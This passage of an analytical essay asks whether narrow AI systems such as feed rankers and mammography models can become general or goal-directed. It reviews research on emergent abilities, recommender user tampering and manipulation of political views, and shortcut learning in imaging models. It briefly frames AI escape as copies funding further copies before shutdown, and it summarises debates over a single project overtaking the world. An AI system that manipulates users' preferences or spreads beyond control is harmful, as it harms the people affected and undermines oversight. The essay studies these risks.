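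#### Is there any line at all?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, is more dismissive than LeCun. In his journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls AGI an illusion in the subtitle and claims that the literature gives no basis for separating general AI from narrow AI. His claim has some support as a criticism of the definitions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues reject each of the seven they examine as contradictory, unachievable or impossible to assess.

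But the difference can be real even if researchers don't agree on where to draw the line. Claude Code can draft a letter, for example, which a nodule detector can't do. Mueller may not welcome it, but his claim also counts against anyone who says that narrow systems are harmless because they are narrow. That argument depends on the distinction as much as the argument that general systems are dangerous because they are general.

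### The case for a threshold

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that small improvements sometimes turn a limited system into a universal one, which can do everything in its domain. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number.

Electronic circuits show the effect more sharply. An AND gate switches on when both its inputs are on, and an OR gate when at least one is. No matter how many of these gates an engineer uses, they can't make a lamp light only when exactly one of two switches is on, because turning on another switch can never turn the lamp off. If the engineer also has NOT gates, which reverse their input, the engineer can build a circuit for any rule that connects switches to lamps. This is a difference in kind in the mechanism sense, and adding one type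 of part removes it.

Deutsch thinks that human minds have made a jump like this. He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and he sees no halfway stage. As with von Neumann's threshold for self-reproducing machines, increasing complexity would at some point produce a system with quite different prospects. But nobody has identified the part that makes a mind a universal explainer, in the way that an engineer can name the NOT gate and prove what it adds. Until someone does, the argument shows that such a threshold is possible but not that intelligence has one, and we can't use it to tell whether Claude Code is past it.

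#### Humans and chimpanzees

Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains but are three to four times as large, and only humans build rockets. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use this comparison in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to describe a "spark of generality" that separates people from chimps. They say they don't know whether AI needs only more scale to acquire this spark, or one new invention, or four. They also don't expect a clear date for when AI acquires it. No one can name the day chess programs reached human level, although they had clearly passed it by the time they were easily beating the world champion.

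In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so their poor results are little evidence of what a chimpanzee-sized brain could do if it had been selected for engineering. AI developers select for useful work at every stage, so he expects weaker systems to be fairly useful before stronger ones arrive, with no sudden jump from useless to dominant.

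Brain size also can't be the whole explanation, since people with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Much of the difference may lie in how well people teach each other. In a toy model, each generation invents one new technique and passes on a fixed share of all it knows. If that share is 50%, the stock of techniques levels off at 2. At 90% it levels off at 10, at 99% at 100, and at 100% it never stops growing. Two species with the same kind of brain could differ modestly in how well they pass on techniques, and one could end up with stone tools and the other with cities. If that is roughly what happened, a threshold in outcome separates chimpanzees from humans, not a gap in mechanism, as with the two flu outbreaks. Software may pass this threshold easily, since every copy of a trained model has everything the original learned.

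#### One fast jump or many small steps

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could go very quickly from below human level to far above it, so that a single project might overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought of intelligence as a large collection of skills and knowledge, with no single advance that would improve them all. He expected advances in one place to spread through trade and imitation, so that no project would get far ahead.

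Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson predicted language models, which became broadly capable through training on one narrow objective, predicting text. A single, fairly simple design turned out to be enough for poetry, law and programming, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. But it needed an enormous amount of human writing to learn from, and several companies have built comparable models within months of one another, as Hanson would have expected.

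The faster route Yudkowsky described is still possible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), then round down. If AI systems also speed up AI research, the growth rate itself could rise. Growth of that sort would in theory reach infinity in a finite time. Some limit flattens the curve before then, but they say nobody yet knows where that limit lies for automated AI research. They think a series of large changes is more likely than one decisive step.

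Kapoor and Narayanan deny that any level of capability has special significance. They expect that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, could arrive unnoticed and would not change world politics immediately. Its economic effects would take decades, because companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. They also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give a system by choosing what it connects to.

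The distinction works well for nodule detectors but is less reassuring for agents, because the more capable an agent is, the harder it is to be sure that the limits people set on its power will hold. Kapoor and Narayanan also allow one exception. They accept that there might be abrupt effects if AI systems could improve themselves without limit, and they want early-warning systems for that. They add that this could happen long before or long after a system meets a particular definition of AGI.

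Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, advises anyone who expects a sudden change to name the milestone that will set it off and explain why. Her suggested milestones include fully automated AI research and AI as adaptable as people. For a colonising intelligence, a natural milestone is when the average copy can set up and pay for more than one further copy before someone shuts it down. Reaching it would take a good deal of generality, but it isn't a threshold in generality, because it would depend as much on how well people guard their computers as on how general the AI is.

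### Sudden abilities in language models

For a time, researchers thought they had observed thresholds of this kind in experiments. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In three-digit addition, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities could appear without warning, testing today's models would not show what the next ones could do.

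Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They traced many of the jumps to the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right with the same probability, independently of the others, its score is that probability to the tenth power:

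| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

Later work has restored part of the original finding. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then began to improve, even when they used smoother scores. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models that differed only in their random starting points. At some sizes, only a few learned a skill. The share that learned it rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only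 one model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump. So some jumps are real and others are artefacts, and the real ones can have gradual causes.

All-or-nothing scoring may be the right way to measure whether an AI system can spread, because an escape succeeds only if every step does. An outside observer would see nothing for years and then a working copy, even though the underlying skill had been improving all along. Testing the steps separately would give some warning that testing the whole escape would not.

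### Do abilities rise together?

A threshold in general ability makes sense only if something like general ability exists. Psychologists found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models. David Ilić (2023) analysed more than a thousand models and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), with 29 models and 27 tasks, needed three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

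The research organisation Epoch AI builds the idea into its Capabilities Index, which reduces each model to one number. The index assumes that a model with capability C will get roughly this score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The constant e is about 2.718, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The index is built on the assumption of a single ability, so it can't prove that there is one. But the assumption fits well enough to be useful for comparing models that never took the same tests. In a separate analysis of its data, Epoch AI found a smaller second dimension. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on this dimension because they were better at agent tasks than their other scores would suggest, and weaker at vision and mathematics.

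There are two reasons not to read too much into the common factor. First, the companies that spend most on training tend to improve their models at everything at once, so scores could rise together even if the abilities behind them were separate. Rich countries similarly have both better roads and better hospitals because they spend more on each. Second, the analyses include only language models. A chess engine would have a superhuman score on one test and nothing on the rest, and so would a nodule detector. If researchers added enough narrow systems to the sample, the common factor would shrink or disappear. The studies therefore show that general-purpose models improve across the board, but they are not evidence that narrow systems are becoming general.

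AI scores have recently risen sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a test in Chollet's tradition that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts an AI into small game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out both the rules and the aim. Humans can solve all of the environments. By the foundation's figures, the best score from a leading AI model at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

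Steady progress could produce scores much like these, which seem to show a threshold. In Epoch's formula with α set to 1, a model whose capability starts 5 points below the benchmark's difficulty and rises by 1 point a month scores 0.7% at the start, 27% after four months and 62% after five and a half. Three results from three models are too few to show that progress was steady, and developers may have worked harder on this test than on others. But the results do show that a score close to zero in March is very weak evidence of what the score will be in September.

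A score also depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. On the same day in September, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context.

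## Do recommendation engines already pursue goals through their users?

A feed ranker, like the nodule detector, is near the bottom on most measures of generality. Unlike the detector, it affects its own later inputs, because a feed can change the people whose clicks the ranker has to predict. The ranker could therefore improve its results either by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. If rankers already change people to make them easier to predict, a narrow system has acquired something like a goal beyond its task without first becoming general.

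### How a feed gets its order

A large platform has too many posts to examine each one whenever somebody opens the app. It first picks out a few hundred or a few thousand candidates by methods that need little computation, such as collecting recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users liked. A bigger model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

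The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and sorts the candidates by their totals. The app records what the user does with the feed, and engineers retrain the model on those records. Today's recommendations therefore shape the data the next version learns from.

The weights strongly affect the ranking. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a post that infuriates the user has a 4% chance of each. Counting only likes and replies, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235. The infuriating post scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.56, so it ranks higher. The model supplied only the probabilities, and people at the company decided that a reply was worth 27 likes.

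### The next click or the next month

Suppose a ranker can show one of two items. The user clicks item A with probability 0.50, and seeing it leaves the user unchanged. The user clicks item B with probability 0.40, but seeing it shifts the user's tastes so that they click each later item with probability 0.70.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with A, and keep showing it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
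| Start with B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.80 |

A ranker that maximises the next click shows A, while one that maximises clicks over all three steps shows B. If the recommendations never ended, B would be better for any discount factor (the weight on later rewards) above 1/3.

A system can learn to recommend B through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and more often repeats those followed by more total reward. It can learn this from records in which people who saw B clicked more afterwards, without any concept of manipulation. It also has no way to measure whether the change in their behaviour was good for them. B might be a chess lesson that gives someone a lifelong hobby or a conspiracy video that drives away their friends, and the system would calculate the same reward if the same clicks followed.

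Most recommendation engines have traditionally been myopic, optimising only for the user's immediate response. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards training them on long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning. YouTube and Meta are among the companies that have published such work.

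### Russell's claim, tested on simulated users

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that algorithms which select content to maximise clicks change users' preferences to make them more predictable, rather than just learning what users already like. He added that people with extreme views may be especially predictable, in which case an algorithm could get more clicks by pushing users towards extremes.

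In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) take the claim to be about reinforcement learning in particular. They propose a test that compares two recommenders trained by the same process, one in the real world and one in a world where recommendations don't affect what users will want later. If the two ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the one trained in the real world is exploiting what Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering.

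They built a small simulation in which a recommender offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They assume, based on research into social media, that articles from the opposing side make a partisan user more partisan. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. The probabilities can't rise above 75%.

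The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users but didn't use this strategy on the centrist, because nothing it showed could shift that user. The strategy could increase total clicks. For example, if ten right-wing articles raise a left-wing user's probability of clicking left-wing articles to 75%, those ten get one click on average and the remaining twenty articles get 15, for a total of 16. Showing left-wing articles throughout would get 12.

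In the actual simulation, the advantage was smaller than this suggests. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with whatever had worked best, got about as many clicks. The recommender still learned the tampering strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so a company could get this behaviour without gaining much from it.

Carroll, Russell and colleagues simulated a myopic recommender and one trained on long-run engagement. Average total engagement was 5.71 with the myopic system and 7.49 with the long-run system, an increase of 31%. But judged by the users' initial preferences, the items they chose were worth 1.99 under the myopic system and −0.08 under the long-run one, so the long-run system engaged users more with items they would originally have had no use for.

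The myopic system also shifted people's tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues then added a penalty for moving users away from their original preferences and from those they would have developed with a random feed. Under the long-run system, engagement fell to 5.28, while the value of the recommendations, judged by users' original preferences, rose to 6.21. At least in this simulation, a company would have to accept less engagement to avoid the problem.

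All these users behaved as the researchers had programmed them to. Carroll and colleagues made simulated people with certain tastes choose less randomly, so that a system would gain by moving others towards those tastes. They acknowledge choosing a setting where the long-run system would act on this incentive. The simulations show that a learner will find and use such an opportunity when one exists, but not whether real people offer one.

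### Can a short-sighted system still manipulate?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training recommenders only on the next click, the obvious remedy, is less reliable than it sounds. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the results, and hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn that behaviour. In the two-item example, the incentive to show B is always present, but training on the next click should keep it hidden.

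In one of their tests, a model guesses two random numbers that both average zero. Zero is the best guess for each in the current round, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes 1 from it later. With ordinary training, the model did not learn to exploit this, and its guesses settled near zero.

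Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With enough copies, the guesses often moved above 0.5. Each copy still learned only from its immediate error, but copies that had happened to make their future easier got better results, so the outer loop duplicated them.

In the second test, a learner plays a game against its own past self. Defecting raises the present reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner with a discount factor of zero should always defect, because it ignores future rewards, but the outer loop often produced learners that cooperated. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a common method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It repeated its actions so often that it credited its current cooperation with the reward for cooperating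 on the previous turn. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues built some drift into a toy news feed, where showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic. Adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift further and faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually remained. Moving the learners between different groups of users removed the incentive in the two simple tests but not in the news feed.

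Real platforms have a version of this outer loop. Engineers give two groups of users different rankers and keep the ranker that performs better, often measured by how much people use the app. If a ranker that happens to show more of item B does well over several weeks, the company may adopt it, even though its training objective covered only the next click. No experiment has shown that platforms have selected for manipulation in this way, but a short-term training objective doesn't rule it out.

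### What real feeds do to people

For Russell's claim to hold on a real platform, the ranker must show people different content from what they would otherwise see, and that content must change them. The change must also make them engage more later, in a way that training or testing can detect. Field experiments give reasonable evidence that rankers alter what people see, some evidence that this changes people, and very little evidence that the changes increase later engagement.

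Milli and colleagues collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had chosen for each of 806 American users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated both sets in mixed order, without knowing which was which. The ranker's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the ranker's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The ranker's tweets were also more hostile to the user's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and made users feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

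Users liked the ranker's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so it held their attention without showing them the political tweets they said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the other side's tweets were removed. Asking people what they want may therefore only make them more comfortable with their own side.

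This experiment covered only one moment, so it can't show that the ranker had a lasting effect on anyone. A ranker that had only learned that angry posts get replies would produce the same result, even if changing the reader brought it no advantage.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users, who installed a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some users' feeds and inserted more of them into other users' feeds. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

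On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw less hostility ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, and those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compared these effects with long-term trends in American opinion and found each equal to about three years of change or slightly more. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People also reported more anger and sadness while reading the more hostile feed, but this effect had faded by the survey after the experiment.

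The most interesting finding about goals may be that engagement (time on the site, posting, likes and reposts) didn't change significantly when Piccardi and colleagues added or removed hostility. A ranker gains from making people hostile only if hostile people then engage more. Likes and reposts moved slightly in the direction Russell would expect, so a larger experiment might find a small gain. But this experiment changed people while leaving their clicks mostly the same, which is not the pattern that makes item B worth showing.

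#### The 2026 experiments

Earlier experiments with Meta found that switching people from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no significant effect on their political attitudes. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that those experiments couldn't show whether the ranked feed had already influenced people's attitudes before the experiments began.

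In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed in 2023. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one. Those who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect in the opposite direction.

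This seems to be because the ranker led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This resembles item B, since one period of exposure changes what a person sees and does from then on. But Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between parties. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that such identities may take far longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. The ranked feed also increased engagement, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in opinions caused the increase. X's ranker might favour conservative posts because users reply to them, because of a weight that somebody chose, or for some other reason.

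In August 2026, Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported on a more recent experiment relevant to these weights, which followed 715 American users of X. The ranker was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the values users had stated in a questionnaire. Replies made up less than 7% of their interactions, but the ranker weighted them much more heavily than likes, so the infuriating post in the earlier calculation is plausible. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company had known about the problem and had since given much more weight to predicted replies on friends' posts. He said this had greatly reduced the amount of ragebait, but outsiders have yet to confirm that.

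Short experiments also miss what happens to the people who post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these people learn from ranking which messages spread, gradually changing what everyone can read. Some of that change would reach the chronological feeds that researchers use as a baseline, so comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones would understate the effect of ranking. This is also influence through users, although the posters have their own goals and the ranker doesn't need any.

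These experiments cannot establish intent, because they measure only what a ranker shows or what happens to people, and different training objectives can produce the same feed. To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, researchers would need a second version of the ranker, trained on the assumption that recommendations do not change users. Only the platforms have the data to attempt to train one.

### Which part is the agent?

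People who talk about what "the algorithm" wants usually conflate a trained model, the process that keeps retraining it and the company that owns both. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to separate them by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A mouse that learns where the cheese is counts as an agent because it will turn left instead of right if someone keeps moving the cheese to the left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, even if the blockage is useful, because it will not change shape if someone widens the pipe.

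A thermostat that has already been built fails this test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the model once its weights are fixed.

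In the two-item example, suppose item B starts to put people off, so that every later click has probability 0.30 instead of 0.70. Over three steps, starting with B is now worth 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.00 expected clicks, compared with 1.50 for A.

| System | Before the change | After the change | Adapts to B's later effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run model with fixed weights | shows B | still shows B | no |
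| Retraining on the next click | shows A | still shows A | no |
| Retraining on long-run clicks | shows B | switches to A | yes |
| The company | chooses what to reward | can change what it rewards | yes |

The model fails the test because it only applies what it learned earlier. Retraining on the next click passes in a limited sense, since it would adapt if people started clicking B immediately, but it doesn't respond to how B changes them. Retraining on long-run clicks does respond to those changes, so how it influences people depends on what that influence achieves. If any part of a recommender other than the company pursues a goal through its users, it is retraining on long-run clicks.

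In practice, the line between the two kinds of retraining is less clear. Other researchers had proposed making recommenders safe by rewarding them for the clicks a user model predicts instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the user model and then the recommendations. The system would therefore still adapt to how it influences people.

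Their test may also be too easy to pass, because a system that keeps up with changes in taste can look from outside like one that causes them on purpose. Suppose cooking videos make people fond of cooking. A ranker trained on the next click will then show them more cooking videos, because they now click on them, and it would show fewer if the videos didn't change their tastes. Its behaviour depends on how videos change people, but it didn't choose the first cooking video in order to change them.

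*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes that the procedure in *Discovering Agents* can find an agent in one description of a system and none in another that is essentially equivalent. The later paper proposes a continuous measure based on how well an assumed goal predicts what the system does. By this measure, a recommender that takes the next week into account could be somewhat more goal-directed than one that considers only the next minute, with no threshold at which a recommender becomes an agent.

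The company most clearly pursues goals through its users. According to Bier, X knew that angry replies were leading people to see more infuriating posts, and it changed its ranking weights. Companies can also do things that no ranker can, such as entering new markets and building data centres. Much of the apparent ambition in a feed belongs to the people who run it, and they can pursue it even if the ranker has no ambition.

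### Recommenders built like language models

A feed ranker might still become more general if engineers rebuilt it around a broader model. Several companies have begun to do this. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta treat a person's history of views and clicks as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and train a model to predict how it continues. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, and accuracy improved steadily with the computing power used for training. Language models improved in the same way, but these sequences record only what people did on a platform and lack the writing about law, medicine or programming that language models learn from.

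Most recommenders select candidates and then rank them, but *OneRec* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, generates a list of videos for a whole session. A second model scores alternative lists, and further training makes the recommender more likely to generate those with higher scores. Kuaishou reported a 1.6% increase in watch time. Because this design optimises the list as a whole, it can account for more than the next click, but a session is far shorter than the weeks over which people's tastes or politics change.

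*PLUM* (2025), by Ruining He and colleagues, adapts a Gemini language model that Google had already trained on general text to recommend YouTube videos. They give each video a short code based on its content, so that similar videos have similar codes, and train the model to write the code of a video the user is likely to watch. The model recommends a video the same way it would write the next word of a sentence.

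A recommender of this kind may know a lot about the world, but that knowledge came from the language model. Kuaishou's *OpenOneRec* report, from the end of 2025, treats the loss of general abilities during recommendation training as a problem engineers have to prevent. None of these four papers reports that learning to recommend made a model better at unrelated work. In these cases a general model took over a narrow task, so they are not examples of a narrow system becoming general.

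A recommender outputs a list of videos or posts, which cannot itself copy the model's weights or rent a server. A feed that changes what voters care about might eventually change the laws that its owner has to follow. But a recommender learns from repetition. It can learn that showing a particular video or post leads to more clicks because millions of people have seen it and the platform has recorded what they did next. A parliament votes on a particular law once, perhaps years after the posts that influenced it, and nothing in the click records connects the vote to those posts.

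Training on long-run engagement can therefore produce a system that steers people towards its objective, but only by choosing what they see next. The system would need other kinds of output to pursue goals it can't reliably achieve this way. Engineers could add these by letting the same model write messages, spend an advertising budget or operate other software.

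## Do medical imaging models become more general as they improve?

The recommender systems with the widest knowledge got it from general language models, not from learning to recommend. Medical imaging is a better test of whether a narrow system can become general by improving at its own task. Developers have refined imaging models for years, and hospitals have measured the results in controlled trials.

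### From a scan to a decision

A mammography classifier, like the nodule detector, learns from scans labelled with whether each woman turned out to have cancer. It is usually a convolutional network, a neural network that passes small filters over the image. It outputs a score that tends to be higher for scans with cancer than for scans without.

Someone then has to choose a cut-off above which a scan gets extra attention. Suppose 70 of 10,000 women have cancer. With the same model, a low cut-off might flag 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without, which is 63 women with cancer and 993 without. A higher cut-off might flag 60% and 2%, which is 42 with cancer and 199 without. A radiologist looks at the scans and decides whom to call back for more tests.

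*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, a convolutional network called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

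| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which in the AI group is 6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do.

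The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, could be. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show only that AI support doesn't raise the rate by 20% or more, and it did show that. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial didn't test the software alone.

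Transpara has improved since the trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). Given a random woman with cancer and a random woman without, version 2.1 gives the woman with cancer the higher score about 93% of the time. Three other models tested on Norwegian data do about as well, so this may be close to the limit for mammograms alone.

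The newer version is better but no more general, because it still only turns a mammogram into a score and some marks.

### Hospital cues and patients' race

An imaging model can nevertheless learn things its developers didn't ask for. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health, then tested them on new scans from the same places and from elsewhere. In three of five comparisons, the detectors did worse on scans from elsewhere. Networks could also identify which of the two institutions a scan came from with over 99.9% accuracy. Pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's scans, so recognising a scan's source helped predict the disease.

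Suppose pneumonia appears in 30 of 100 scans from one hospital and 3 of 100 from another. A model could ignore the lungs and give every scan from the first hospital the same high score and every scan from the second the same low score. It would still rank a random pneumonia scan above a random healthy one 74% of the time, counting ties as half. This method would not help it detect pneumonia at a third hospital.

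Zech and colleagues then created training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rates were equal, the detector performed consistently at a third hospital system. When they differed tenfold, it scored higher on scans from the original institutions by learning something less widely useful, and the gain didn't carry over to the third system.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks could learn to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which radiologists can't do. The networks could still do this when the images were so degraded that people could hardly recognise them as scans. These networks were trained to predict race, so the result didn't show that disease detectors also pick it up. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) tested disease detectors and found information about race, sex and age in their internal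 features. Models with more of this information in their features tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Removing the information made models fairer at the original hospitals, but often not at new ones. William Lotter (2024) traced part of the racial signal in chest X-rays to how staff take and process the images, so the signal also partly reflects differences between hospitals.

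Features like these mostly let a detector make wider use of the same pixels, though they can look like the beginnings of generality. If a pneumonia detector's features also carry information about age, a developer could attach a second output and train it to estimate age from relatively few labelled scans. That would count for something on Chollet's measure of intelligence, because earlier training lets the system learn the next task from fewer examples. But the system still takes in only chest X-rays, and a person has to choose the new task, supply the labels and attach the output.

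### Foundation models for medicine

Developers have turned this reuse of features into a method. The model CheXzero (2022) learned from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. Training taught it to represent each X-ray and its report with similar lists of numbers, and mismatched pairs with different ones. To look for pneumonia, a user can check whether an X-ray's numbers are closer to those for "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Nobody has to label X-rays for each disease, and the same model can check for any condition that reports describe.

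In 2023 Michael Moor and colleagues proposed going much further with what they called generalist medical AI. A single model would accept any mixture of scans, records and text, and a doctor could give it a new task by describing it in words. This was a plan at the time, and the systems closest to it connected a language model to an image encoder, the part of a model that turns pixels into features.

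One of them is Google's MedGemma, which anyone can download. The newest version, described in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), can also answer questions about three-dimensional CT and MRI scans, draw boxes around parts of the anatomy on a chest X-ray, compare X-rays taken at different times, write a diagnosis from a microscope slide, and extract results from laboratory reports. The table compares its scores on the imaging tasks with the better of those from Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

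| Task | MedGemma 1 | MedGemma 1.5 | Better Gemini 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a condition present on a CT scan? (guessing: 50%) | 58.2% | 61.1% | 62.9% |
| Is a condition present on an MRI scan? (guessing: 50%) | 51.3% | 64.7% | 60.3% |
| Has a chest condition improved, stayed stable or worsened? (guessing: 33%) | 61.1% | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Boxes around anatomy (overlap with the correct box) | 3.1% | 38.0% | 39.1% |
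| Diagnosis from a slide (overlap with the pathologist's wording) | 2.2 | 49.4 | 13.9 |

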